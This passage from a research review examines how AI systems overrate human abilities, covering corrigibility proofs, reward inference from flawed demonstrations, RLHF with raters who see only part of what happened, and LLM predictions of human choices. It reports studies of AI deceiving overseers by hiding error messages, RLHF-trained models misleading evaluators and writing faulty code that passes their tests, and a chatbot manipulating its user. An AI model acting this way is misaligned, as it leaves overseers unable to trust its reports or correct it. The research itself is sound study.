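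An alternative is shutdown alignment, Carey and Everitt's term for an AI shutting down whenever a vigilant person would want it to, whether or not the real person asks. It doesn't need constant supervision, and with caution it is enough to make the AI beneficial. But in their example, a chatbot manipulates its user into requesting the reverse of what they value, works out what they value, and then does the opposite of what they request, so it still shuts down at the right times. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the same chatbot would score −1, against 0 for shutting down. Shutdown alignment can therefore serve a person whose requests are unreliable, but it doesn't leave that person in control.

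### Proving corrigibility without trusting the human

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* avoids the incentive to bypass people by rewarding deference directly. The assistant has five separate rewards, in order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The first reward is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off, and it is weighted heavily enough to outweigh anything the assistant could gain from the other four by not waiting.

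Nayebi proves that in a single round of the partially observable game, the best policy for this assistant is always to wait, leave the switch alone and send only true messages. The result holds whatever each side knows and however often the human makes mistakes. The paradoxes that Garber and colleagues found don't arise, because the assistant's reward for waiting doesn't depend on how useful the human's answer will be. In File Deletion, it would wait whichever type of code it had. If it couldn't tell the person which type it had, the payoff would be 1 instead of 7/4.

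The theorem about the assistant guarantees a working switch without assuming that the human is competent, but the claim that people benefit assumes that the human uses the switch correctly. As the case of Nayebi's careless overseer showed, a fully corrigible AI can still do harm. To get from corrigibility to what Nayebi calls net human benefit, Proposition 3 assumes that the overseer is vigilant and that the situation satisfies caution. Since the assistant is also obedient, the benefit then follows from Carey and Everitt's result.

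Vigilance appears again when Nayebi allows for errors in training. Let g be the average task payoff when the assistant commits no safety failure, such as acting without permission or lying, and let B be the largest possible size of the payoff. The single-round theorem guarantees a nonnegative benefit if training errors are small enough to keep the bound on the probability of failure at or below

g / (B + g)

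With B = 10 and g = 1, this is about 9 percent. But Nayebi assumes that g is at least zero, and equates this with vigilance. If an overseer always approves an action worth −1 when stopping is worth 0, g is −1. Better training won't make the benefit positive, because the assistant already does everything the theorem requires.

The theorem for many rounds also assumes vigilance, and its condition for a guaranteed benefit is much harder to meet because g must be at least B. No payoff can exceed B, so every round must earn the maximum, and the formula then allows no training error. The bounds on disobedience and loss of control don't depend on this condition.

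Nayebi calls the vigilance assumptions "mild", while Carey and Everitt call the requirement of certain vigilance strict. The Autopilot crashes support Carey and Everitt's description, because drivers could override the software by braking, but many braked too late or not at all.

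## What does an AI conclude about our wishes if it overrates our abilities?

If an AI studied the Autopilot crash logs to learn what drivers want, and assumed that they brake whenever they want to, it would conclude that many of them didn't mind crashing. Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what they do, say or approve. It always depends on an assumption about how well people act on their wishes. If the AI overrates them, it will treat their mistakes as preferences.

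### A choice and its alternatives

The best-known form of reward inference is inverse reinforcement learning. A program watches someone perform a task and looks for a reward function, meaning a payoff function, under which the behavior makes sense. Early versions assumed perfect demonstrators. Researchers soon replaced them with the Boltzmann-rational people of the earlier sections. If the person's reward function is r, the probability that they choose option c is

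P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the *choice set*, the actions the person is really able to take. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably they pick the better options. Given two options whose rewards differ by 1, someone with β = 0 picks the better one half the time, someone with β = 1 picks it 73 percent of the time, and someone with β = 5 almost always picks it.

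The AI uses this formula to infer a goal from an observed choice. It starts with a probability for each possible reward function and raises the probability of those under which the choice was likely.

The AI can overrate the person if its choice set includes options they didn't have or if it sets β too high. In both cases, it sees the person pass over a better option and concludes that they didn't think it was better.

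*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still applies the model to several kinds of feedback, including an off switch. Someone watching a robot can halt it or let it continue, so letting it continue counts as evidence that they prefer what it is doing. A supervisor who never halts the robot because they are distracted would therefore seem to approve of everything it does.

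### The coffee cup

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a person using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. An expert could keep the cup upright, but this user can't coordinate all the joints, and even their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. The robot considers two possible goals, keeping the cup upright and spilling the coffee, and treats them as equally likely.

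Suppose, for illustration, that the upright goal rewards the share of coffee kept, the spilling goal rewards the share spilled, and β is 4. After the robot watches the user spill three quarters of a cup, the probability it assigns to the upright goal depends on the choice set, as the table shows.

| What the robot thinks the user could have done | After one demonstration | After three |
|---|---|---|
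| Spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent | 12% | 0.2% |
| Spilled 75 or 100 percent | 73% | 95% |
| Only what they did | 50% | 50% |

The second row describes the user correctly. The robot in the first row compares the spill with trajectories that only an expert could produce, and most of those spill less. If the user keeps giving demonstrations, this robot becomes more certain of the wrong goal.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove three propositions about such errors. For the proofs, they assume that the user always picks the best option available to them, that the robot's estimate of the choice set includes what the user did, and that no two options tie. The robot can then rule out every possible goal that doesn't completely explain the choice.

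The first proposition is that a robot that overestimates the choice set will be at least as confident as one that knows the true set, and a robot that underestimates it will be at most as confident. Each extra option may serve some goal better than the user's choice did, which would let the robot rule that goal out. A robot that considers only some of the options therefore can't rule out more goals than one that considers them all.

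In the worst case, a robot that overestimates a person's abilities learns the wrong reward. It may assume the person has an option that would serve their true goal better than anything they can really do. When the person doesn't choose that option, the robot rules out the true goal. If only one other goal fits the person's choice, the robot becomes certain of that one.

In the worst case, a robot that underestimates the person learns nothing from their choice. If it thinks the person had only one option, that option would be the best available whatever their goal, so the robot's beliefs don't change. But the robot never rules out the true goal, because the best of all the person's real options is also the best of any smaller set that includes it.

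Learning nothing is safer than learning the wrong goal only if the robot stays cautious afterward. A robot that considers both goals equally likely still has to decide how to hold the cup. A robot that expects clumsiness can also mistake a skilled user's deliberate tipping of the cup for a failed attempt to keep it level. Under the assumptions of the proofs, it would keep both explanations open, but a robot that acts only on its best guess could choose wrongly.

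Waiting for people to reveal their limits takes too long, because people who are trying to teach well rarely give their worst demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a user with β = 5 can either tilt the cup or flip it over, there is at most a 29 percent chance that they will flip it even once in 50 demonstrations. Their method instead estimates the choice set from the demonstrations, adding similar or simpler movements that the user could probably have made: the same path with small random errors, a path that needs fewer joystick commands, and a path with steadier commands. The user's real demonstration keeps the cup fairly level compared with these, so the robot infers that the user wanted it level.

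They tested the method with ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to control a seven-joint arm. The students gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks: moving trash around an obstacle, stacking a marker while the arm moved erratically, and carrying coffee. The standard method, which assumes that people can demonstrate anything, reproduced their flawed movements. A method that considered only random variations did not fully recover what they wanted. The new method estimated the reward more accurately and produced nearly ideal movements, and the students rated it significantly higher. However, the experimenters chose tasks that nobody could demonstrate properly, and assuming that people have limited abilities works best on such tasks.

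### Overrating how reliably people choose

A robot can know exactly what someone is able to do and still expect too few mistakes. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied this error in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* by varying the robot's estimate of β, the person's rationality level. They show that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the estimate rises. If the chosen option is 1 point worse than the best one, that likelihood is at most exp(−β), which is 37 percent for β = 1 and 0.7 percent for β = 5.

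Underestimating β does less damage. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is still among the best explanations of their choices, whatever β the robot assumes. Assuming too low a β only makes the robot less sure of that reward function than it could be.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this in simulated grid worlds where a reward function gave each color of square a value. A robot received five pieces of feedback and inferred the values. One version assumed β = 1, another estimated β from earlier feedback about known rewards, and a third was given the true β. When the simulated people were very unreliable, assuming β = 1 led to much worse results than estimating β, which worked about as well as using the true value.

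Real mistakes often follow a pattern, so the experiments also included simulated people with systematic biases. Estimating β helped with people who were shortsighted or who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with people who were too optimistic, because no single level of random error described their behavior well.

A small study with seven people gave similar results. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery, but comparing two paths was easy. Estimating β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped especially when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. A robot that overrates people's skill at demonstrating will keep asking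 for demonstrations when it could learn more from an easier question.

### Learning from mistakes

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that an AI can often learn more from irrational people than from perfectly rational ones, if it knows what kind of mistakes they make. They simulated people with about eight biases, such as shortsightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. For every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses, at least one strength of the bias made people's goals easier to infer than those of rational people.

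Their driving example shows why. Drivers who plan far enough ahead all merge between two other cars, so an observer can't tell how much each one cares about speed. Among shortsighted drivers, those who care a lot about speed swerve off the road to overtake, and the others merge. With four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost nothing about which one they had, while those who planned three steps ahead revealed about half the information needed to identify it.

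In the same experiments, an AI that wrongly treated people with systematic biases as Boltzmann-rational could reach conclusions worse than its initial guesses, so it would have done better to ignore their behavior. In one grid world, a shortsighted person heads for a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The AI assumes they considered both and concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

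The AI could avoid this with an imperfect model. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to do better than the Boltzmann model. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act shortsightedly when they teach robots, though their experiments used only simulated people.

### How accurate must the model be?

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behavior, so the effect of small errors in the model matters. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a slightly wrong model can lead an AI to infer either a slightly wrong goal or a completely wrong one.

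Hong and colleagues' negative result applies to any task with a continuous range of actions. However small the permitted error in the human model, they can construct a person who stays within that error but whose inferred reward is far from the true one. The construction changes the person's behavior only at the exact actions in the data. In a simple example, the person picks a number between 0 and 1. They behave as the AI expects, except that for a few extreme goals they are a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny interval around the one the AI observed. Because the AI doesn't know about this quirk, it infers some other goal. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely to exist.

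Their positive result limits the damage under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that if an action becomes less likely as some reward rises, it can't become more likely again as that reward rises further. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. When the condition holds for both the person and the model,

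average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the model's error is a standard measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the person's real ones. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. The theorem assumes that enough good data would identify the true reward, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails.

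Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players land a spacecraft on a pad. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The AI had to infer where the pad was, and if it took the players for experts, it could mistake the crash site for their target. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the AI different models of the players, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The closer the model was to the players' real behavior, the more accurately the AI located the pad.

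A later analysis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), compares how robust standard models of the human are to misspecification, meaning errors in the model itself. The model of a perfectly optimal person is not robust to any misspecification, while the Boltzmann model is robust to several kinds. Allowing for some human error therefore makes an inference more robust, even if people's errors aren't really random.

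Experimenters can also change what people do so that it fits the model better. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants physically guided a robot arm through two tasks. When the robot told them which features of the task to pay attention to, it learned a better reward from their demonstrations. It could then give those features more weight, because people had probably considered them. Without the explanation, a person might have neglected a feature because they didn't care about it or hadn't thought of it. The explanations didn't significantly reduce people's workload, since participants still had to move the arm the same number of times.

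### When raters see only part of what happened

Developers of large language models rely more on ratings than on demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a program called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and training adjusts the AI to get high scores from it. The usual theory makes an informed-human assumption, that raters see everything relevant about what the AI has done. But an AI agent may run hundreds of commands or read web pages that the rater never sees.

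*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an AI that installs software while the user sees only a log. The AI has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install a second program. This attempt succeeds half the time. Success brings the total to 11, and failure brings it to −4. The AI can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure makes the total −5 because the user dislikes it slightly more than a visible one.

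If the log mentions only the driver, the user can't tell whether the AI stopped there or hid a failure. If they consider both equally likely, they value that log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. This is better than the −4 they give to a visible failure.

| What the AI does after installing the driver | True average payoff | Average payoff as the user judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the second program and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
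| Tries the second program and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on the user's judgments therefore teaches the AI to hide errors, and in a simulation with these values it did. In general, if a hidden failure costs r points more than a visible one, and the user suspects a hidden failure with probability p when the log is silent, hiding pays whenever

p < 5 / (5 + r)

Here r is 1, so the user would have to be at least 83 percent sure of a hidden failure to remove the incentive. The user in this model judges the log sensibly given their beliefs, but doesn't know the AI's policy. Someone who knew that this AI always tried the installation and hid its errors would know that a silent log meant failure and value it at −5. Lang and colleagues show that ratings from an ideal reasoner who knew the AI's exact policy would not be distorted this way, even if this person observed nothing.

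A user's suspicion can also lead the AI to make the wrong choice. If the installation succeeds only 10 percent of the time, the AI should stop after the driver and keep its 1 point. But a user who is 90 percent sure that a silent log hides a failure will value stopping at −4.4, while an attempt with visible errors averages −2.5. The AI therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because stopping would look like hiding a failure.

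Lang and colleagues call the first problem *deceptive inflation*, where the AI earns better ratings by making people overestimate its results more. The second is *overjustification*, where the AI gives up real value to stop people from underestimating its results. Their main theorem covers cases where each course of events always produces the same observations. In these cases, if training on ratings leads to a policy that isn't the best, and the best policy wouldn't have received the highest ratings, the trained policy must show at least one of the two problems.

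### Modeling what raters believe

If the AI knew what raters could see and what they inferred, it could try to correct for their mistakes. Lang and colleagues tested this on four simulated cases in which standard training failed. With the correct model of the raters' beliefs, the AI learned the best policy in three of them, although one of those successes was due to luck.

The AI still learned to hide errors in the case shown in the table. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI has suppressed error messages, so the AI can't tell from the ratings whether the user values the two kinds of success equally. It could assign an enormous value to success with suppressed errors and still explain every rating. Lang and colleagues prove that when the ratings leave no such ambiguity, small errors in the model of the user's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred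 payoffs.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea by describing raters' beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program contains a security flaw. This is more realistic than assuming that a rater has a belief about every detail. Suppose a rater gives a program 8 points because they missed a flaw in it. An AI that assumes raters notice everything will learn that flawed programs can be worth 8 points. If the AI instead knows that the rater believed the program was sound, it will learn that sound programs are worth 8 points. It will then need other evidence to learn how bad the flaw is, such as a low rating for a program in which the rater did find one.

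In some of the paper's examples, the ratings identify the correct payoffs even though the rater misreads some outputs. In others, more than one payoff function remains possible unless the AI can rule some out in advance. Both results require the AI to know how the rater forms beliefs, so the approach replaces the assumption that people see everything with a demanding assumption about what the AI knows about people.

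The system that learns from the ratings may lack information too. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a conversation in which something important, such as the user's situation, is never directly visible. A reward model that uses only the latest observation can't distinguish situations that look the same but call for different responses. The paper instead uses the whole history to estimate the hidden situation, and derives a limit on the resulting error in the reward.

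### What training does to human raters

Training can turn a small bias in the ratings into a large bias in the AI's behavior. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into true acceptability, with weight α, and an irrelevant feature that raters like, with weight 1 − α. Suppose an AI starts out equally likely to give a plain correct answer or a polished wrong one, and its reward gives correctness a weight of 0.4 and polish a weight of 0.6. In the paper's formula, a parameter λ controls how closely training keeps the AI to its original behavior, with a smaller λ allowing more change. The share of correct answers falls from 50 percent to 12 percent when λ = 0.1, and to 2 percent when λ = 0.05.

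Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with human evaluators. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards based on human judgments or designed to resemble them. People with relevant experience then had up to three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after the models were trained, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. Evaluators also accepted more of the wrong outputs. For example, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from about 30 to 48 percent.

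Although nobody had instructed them to mislead people, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own simple tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the task and their errors misled people far less often. The evaluators had the passage or could run the program, but they didn't have enough time to check everything. An AI that treats approval given under a deadline as a considered judgment overrates its evaluators, much as the coffee robot overrates its user.

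*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found related effects. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent. On a test in which an assistant advises shoppers, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

*RLHS* (2025) describes an experiment in which raters received information they lacked at first. Participants consulted a shopping assistant, decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction. After considering how the purchase would turn out, they rated their satisfaction again and chose whether to keep or return the item. Immediate satisfaction was marginally higher with the assistant trained on immediate ratings, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had a reason to prefer it.

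Some ratings may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without having an opinion or make one up from the wording of the question, especially on matters of value. In their study of two sets of training data, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. But selecting consistent raters wouldn't remove the errors in the experiment with human evaluators, because someone who finds a wrong answer convincing may approve it every time.

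## Do AI systems in practice expect too much of people?

A language model has no explicit model of human behavior to inspect, but researchers can ask it what people will do and compare its answers with what people did. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, ran this test on 9,831 choices between two gambles. One problem might offer $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. The choices came from a larger dataset in which at least 15 people had answered each problem.

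All five language models dated from 2024. Each predicted which gamble a participant would choose. Every model except Claude 3 Opus also predicted the share of people choosing each gamble and made the choices itself. The researchers compared the predictions with people's real choices and with the simple rule of taking the gamble with the highest expected value (the sum of each payoff times its probability). The table gives the correlations for the first task when the models reasoned step by step. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

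| Who made the predictions or choices | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People themselves | | 0.48 |

GPT-4o therefore expected people to follow the rule almost perfectly, but people didn't. Its average squared error was 0.164, which means its predictions of the share of people who chose a gamble were typically off by about 40 percentage points. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models followed the rule less closely, but most also predicted people's choices less accurately. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes ignored the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

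Choosing the option with the lower expected value isn't always a mistake, though. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $12 may dislike risk. An AI that predicts they will gamble has then misjudged what they want rather than how well they pursue it. The gambling data can't fully separate these two errors.

### People overrate one another too

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem, inferring what someone wants from what they choose. In an earlier psychology experiment, participants had ranked 47 choices between bundles of candies by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. Their rankings correlated 0.98 with a model that assumes choosers are nearly rational. GPT-4o's rankings correlated 0.95 with the rational model and 0.97 with people's rankings. When the bundles contained electric shocks instead of candies, GPT-4o's rankings again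 correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the best rational model's (0.74).

So people choose less rationally than they expect others to. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which people predicted that others would gamble in a more risk-neutral way than they did themselves. This could explain why people who check a language model's picture of human behavior find it realistic. If an AI mistook an error for a preference, as the robot did with the spilled coffee, a human reviewer might well make the same mistake.

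Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the 9,831 choices, so their results can't show whether GPT-4o overrates people more than people overrate each other.

### Guessing what others will guess

Strategic games test expectations more directly because a good move depends on what the others do. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and four newer models on a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be 50 and the best guess about 33. If everyone worked that out, the best guess would be 22, and so on down to 0. Everyone choosing 0 is the Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

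Real people rarely get that far. In the classic experiment, students picked 36.73 on average when the target was two-thirds of the group's average, and 27.05 when it was half. Alekseenko and colleagues told each model that it was playing against 17 such students and collected 50 answers for each version. The table adds, next to each guess, the group average that would have made it exactly right.

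| Player | Guess (two-thirds) | Average it would suit | Guess (half) | Average it would suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.80 | 4 | 2.00 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.86 | 22 | 9.17 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.22 | 24 | 12.72 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 22.01 | 33 | 20.42 | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.24 | 33 | 19.58 | 39 |
| Students | 36.73 | 55 | 27.05 | 54 |

Every model guessed lower than the students, as a player who wants to win against them should. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do, but that doesn't mean the models overrated the students. In the two-thirds version, the winning number was about 24, so the two GPT models came close, while Llama overrated the students so badly that it would have lost. In the half version, Claude was almost exactly right, and the GPT models guessed too high, as if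 the students were less sophisticated than they were. The students' own guesses imply that they expected an average of about 55 and so underrated one another, whereas people overrate one another when they interpret each other's choices of candy.

These calculations assume that each player chose the best reply to the guesses they expected, which is doubtful. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is a safe choice against any opponent, and none of the models worked this out. The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents, so a guess may partly show how the model imitates a student.

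The models did adjust their guesses when given information about their opponents. Gemini guessed 0.38 on average against people with high scores on a test of careful reasoning and 24.92 against people with low scores. Claude's average guesses were 8.48 and 27.88. An AI's default assumptions about people can therefore change, but someone has to tell it whom it is dealing with.

### Predicting who will get it wrong

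Exam questions have right answers, so they measure competence without depending on taste. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to estimate how difficult questions from four exams were for students, and compared the estimates with data from real test-takers. The models had the correct answer to each question. Their estimates clustered toward the easy end of the scale, which means they overestimated the students.

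The models also did poorly at ranking the questions by difficulty. The average correlation between their rankings and the actual difficulty for students was 0.28, and GPT-5 (0.34) did worse than the older GPT-4.1 (0.44). On the US medical licensing exam, more than 90 percent of the models solved 70 percent of the questions that students found hardest. A model's own performance is therefore a poor guide to which questions people find hard.

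Asking a model to imagine a weaker student hardly helped. When GPT-5 answered the medical questions as a weak student, its accuracy fell only from 94.6 to 93.9 percent. Averaging its difficulty estimates across several imagined skill levels raised its correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, but Li and colleagues attribute this to random errors canceling out. They used only simple instructions and suggest that examples of real students' mistakes might work better.

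Developers of tutoring software have the same problem when they use language models as practice students. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a "competence paradox", in which a capable model's knowledge and habit of being helpful override the instruction to know less. It cites research showing that simulated students solve problems at different rates from real ones and make different kinds of errors. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), seven models played students with a specific misconception. They dropped the misconception and worked out the right answer at any hint of a correction.

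An AI that tested a warning on simulated users like these would conclude that one sentence was enough to inform them. In the earlier savings tool example, the AI might predict that a short notice would let nearly everyone spot the hazard, when many real customers would read the notice and carry on as before.

### Is the bias shrinking?

The evidence doesn't show that the problem shrinks as models become more capable. In Liu and colleagues' results, the correlation between models' predictions and people's actual choices rose by 0.15 from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, while the correlation with the expected-value rule rose by 0.37. Size had a similar effect in the guessing game. The smallest Llama model that Alekseenko and colleagues tested, with 1 billion parameters, guessed 53 on average in the two-thirds version, and the largest, with 405 billion, guessed 17.66. The smallest model probably wasn't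 better at predicting students' guesses, since 53 is roughly what random guessing would give.

AI systems have made some progress in predicting how hard exam questions are for people. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5's difficulty ratings correlated 0.44 with real results on questions from the medical licensing exam and 0.49 on an exam for physician assistants. GPT-5 had reached 0.36 on the larger set from which the licensing exam questions were taken. But these correlations measure only whether a model puts the questions in the right order, so a model that greatly underestimated the difficulty of every question could still score 1.

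Other studies examine the models' own choices instead of their predictions. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve models from four companies questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases, including six about preferences. For example, most people who have just received $1,000 prefer another $500 for certain to an even chance of another $1,000. Given $2,000, most prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to losing $500 for certain. The final amounts are the same in both cases, so a person who cares only about those amounts would choose the same way both times. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so for only one.

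On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, the newer and larger models were instead more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. If models used themselves as a guide to people, the newer and larger ones might therefore be better at predicting what people like but overrate how well people judge evidence by more. But all twelve models date from 2023 and 2024, and Bini and colleagues didn't ask them to predict anyone else's answers.

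Extended reasoning seems to bring models' own choices closer to the textbook standard of rationality. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models become more consistent with expected-utility theory when they reason before answering, and that they maximize expected gains unless instructed otherwise. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did, but newer models chose more consistently than people, so a model that matches people's average behavior doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes.

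A model's own behavior is an unreliable sign of how well it predicts people's behavior. *CogJev* (2026) tested how well models performed tasks themselves and how well they predicted what people would do. On one task, Nox scored highest of the open models but predicted people slightly worse than a uniform guess would have, while Minitaur predicted them best. On another task, Nox led in both. *CogBattery* (2026) compared models with people on classic psychological tasks and found that larger models don't consistently behave more like people.

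None of these later studies repeats Liu and colleagues' test on a 2026 model, so the size of the bias in current systems is unknown. The weakness in imitating less able people has persisted. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (November 2026) describes it as an open problem that models often know more than the learners they are supposed to simulate.

### Why overrating a partner isn't cautious

Assuming that the other player is very good is safe in a two-player zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins the other loses. The best possible opponent is then also the most dangerous, so a player who prepares for that opponent will do at least as well against anyone weaker.

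In a cooperative game, both players want the same result, so the best possible partner is the least dangerous one. A plan that relies on having this partner offers no protection if the actual partner is worse. The table shows the difference with invented payoffs to an AI.

| Game and plan | Best possible player | Ordinary player |
|---|---|---|
| Contest, solid defense | 0 | 2 |
| Contest, risky trap | −5 | 8 |
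| Teamwork, quick handover | 10 | −5 |
| Teamwork, slow but simple | 6 | 5 |

An AI that expects the best possible player chooses the solid defense in the contest and the quick handover in the teamwork. If the other player is ordinary, the AI gets 2 in the contest instead of the 0 it expected. It could have had 8 by setting the trap, so it missed a higher score, but its mistake did no harm. In the teamwork it gets −5 instead of the 10 it expected, and both players lose. Making the handover more demanding could make this loss as large as we like.

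In rock-paper-scissors, the cautious strategy of choosing at random wins a third of the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does, but it can't take advantage of an opponent's weaknesses. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had language models play 300-round games against 15 simple programs with exploitable habits, which 411 people had also played. To win more than a third of the rounds, a player had to spot those habits. The strongest models did this better than people, apparently because they tracked the opponent in more detail. Models can therefore learn another player's weaknesses from a long record, at least when the opponent is a program with regular habits, but an AI has no such record of someone relying on it for the first time.

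The protection also depends on there being only two players. In the two-player guessing game, 0 can't lose to any other number, but against 17 real students it loses to guesses in the twenties, even though all the players are still competing for the same prize.

If an AI expects people to cooperate as much as it does, it may also trust them too much. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen studies of strategic games and found that models were usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. In one of those studies, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of one-off prisoner's dilemmas, where each player gains by betraying the other, while people cooperated in 37 percent.

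In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested the cooperative case in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and score points by delivering soup. They trained some agents by pairing them with copies of themselves. These agents did very well together but much worse with people, who didn't make the moves a copy would have made. Agents trained with a model that imitated recorded human play did better with real people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues used no human recordings. They trained an agent with a wide range of partners, including half-trained ones that still played badly, and it cooperated better with people than agents trained with copies of themselves did.

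### The AI's mistake or the designer's

The designers of the Overcooked agents trained them with skilled partners. The agents learned to play well with those partners, but they didn't necessarily hold a mistaken belief about people. An AI can also predict people accurately while its designers rely on a false assumption about them. The company that tested its savings tool only on its own engineers could have had better predictions of its customers and still made the same mistake, unless someone there had used those predictions.

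People who review an AI's work may miss its errors, although designers commonly assume they will catch them. The raters misled during training are one reason to doubt that assumption, and an experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) is another. Participants answered reasoning questions, stated how confident they were, and could then revise their answers. On their own, they were right about 66 percent of the time and thought they were right 70 percent of the time. Seeing an AI's answer made them 5.6 to 7 percentage points more accurate, but it raised their confidence by more. Their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer, and by 7.6 if they also saw how confident the AI was.

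When the AI was somewhat less sure, stating 80 to 90 percent confidence, its answers didn't make people more accurate, but people still became more overconfident. A designer who treated a confident approval as evidence of careful checking would be wrong most often in these cases. However, the participants judged single answers to short questions, and someone supervising an agent through hundreds of actions may behave differently.

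Adding reviewers helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Three reviewers who each miss 10 percent of errors would all miss the same error only 0.1 percent of the time if their mistakes were independent, but people tend to fail on the same items. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined people who labeled images, judged emotions in video clips or forecast world events. Three people were all wrong about the same item 39 times as often as independent errors would predict for the images, and 2.7 times as often for the clips and the forecasts. Even among the most accurate tenth of forecasters, all three were wrong on 2.95 percent of questions, compared with the 0.15 percent expected from independent errors. These people weren't reviewing AI systems, but a designer who multiplies reviewers' error rates together is assuming independence, which did not hold in these tasks.

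### From averages to guarantees

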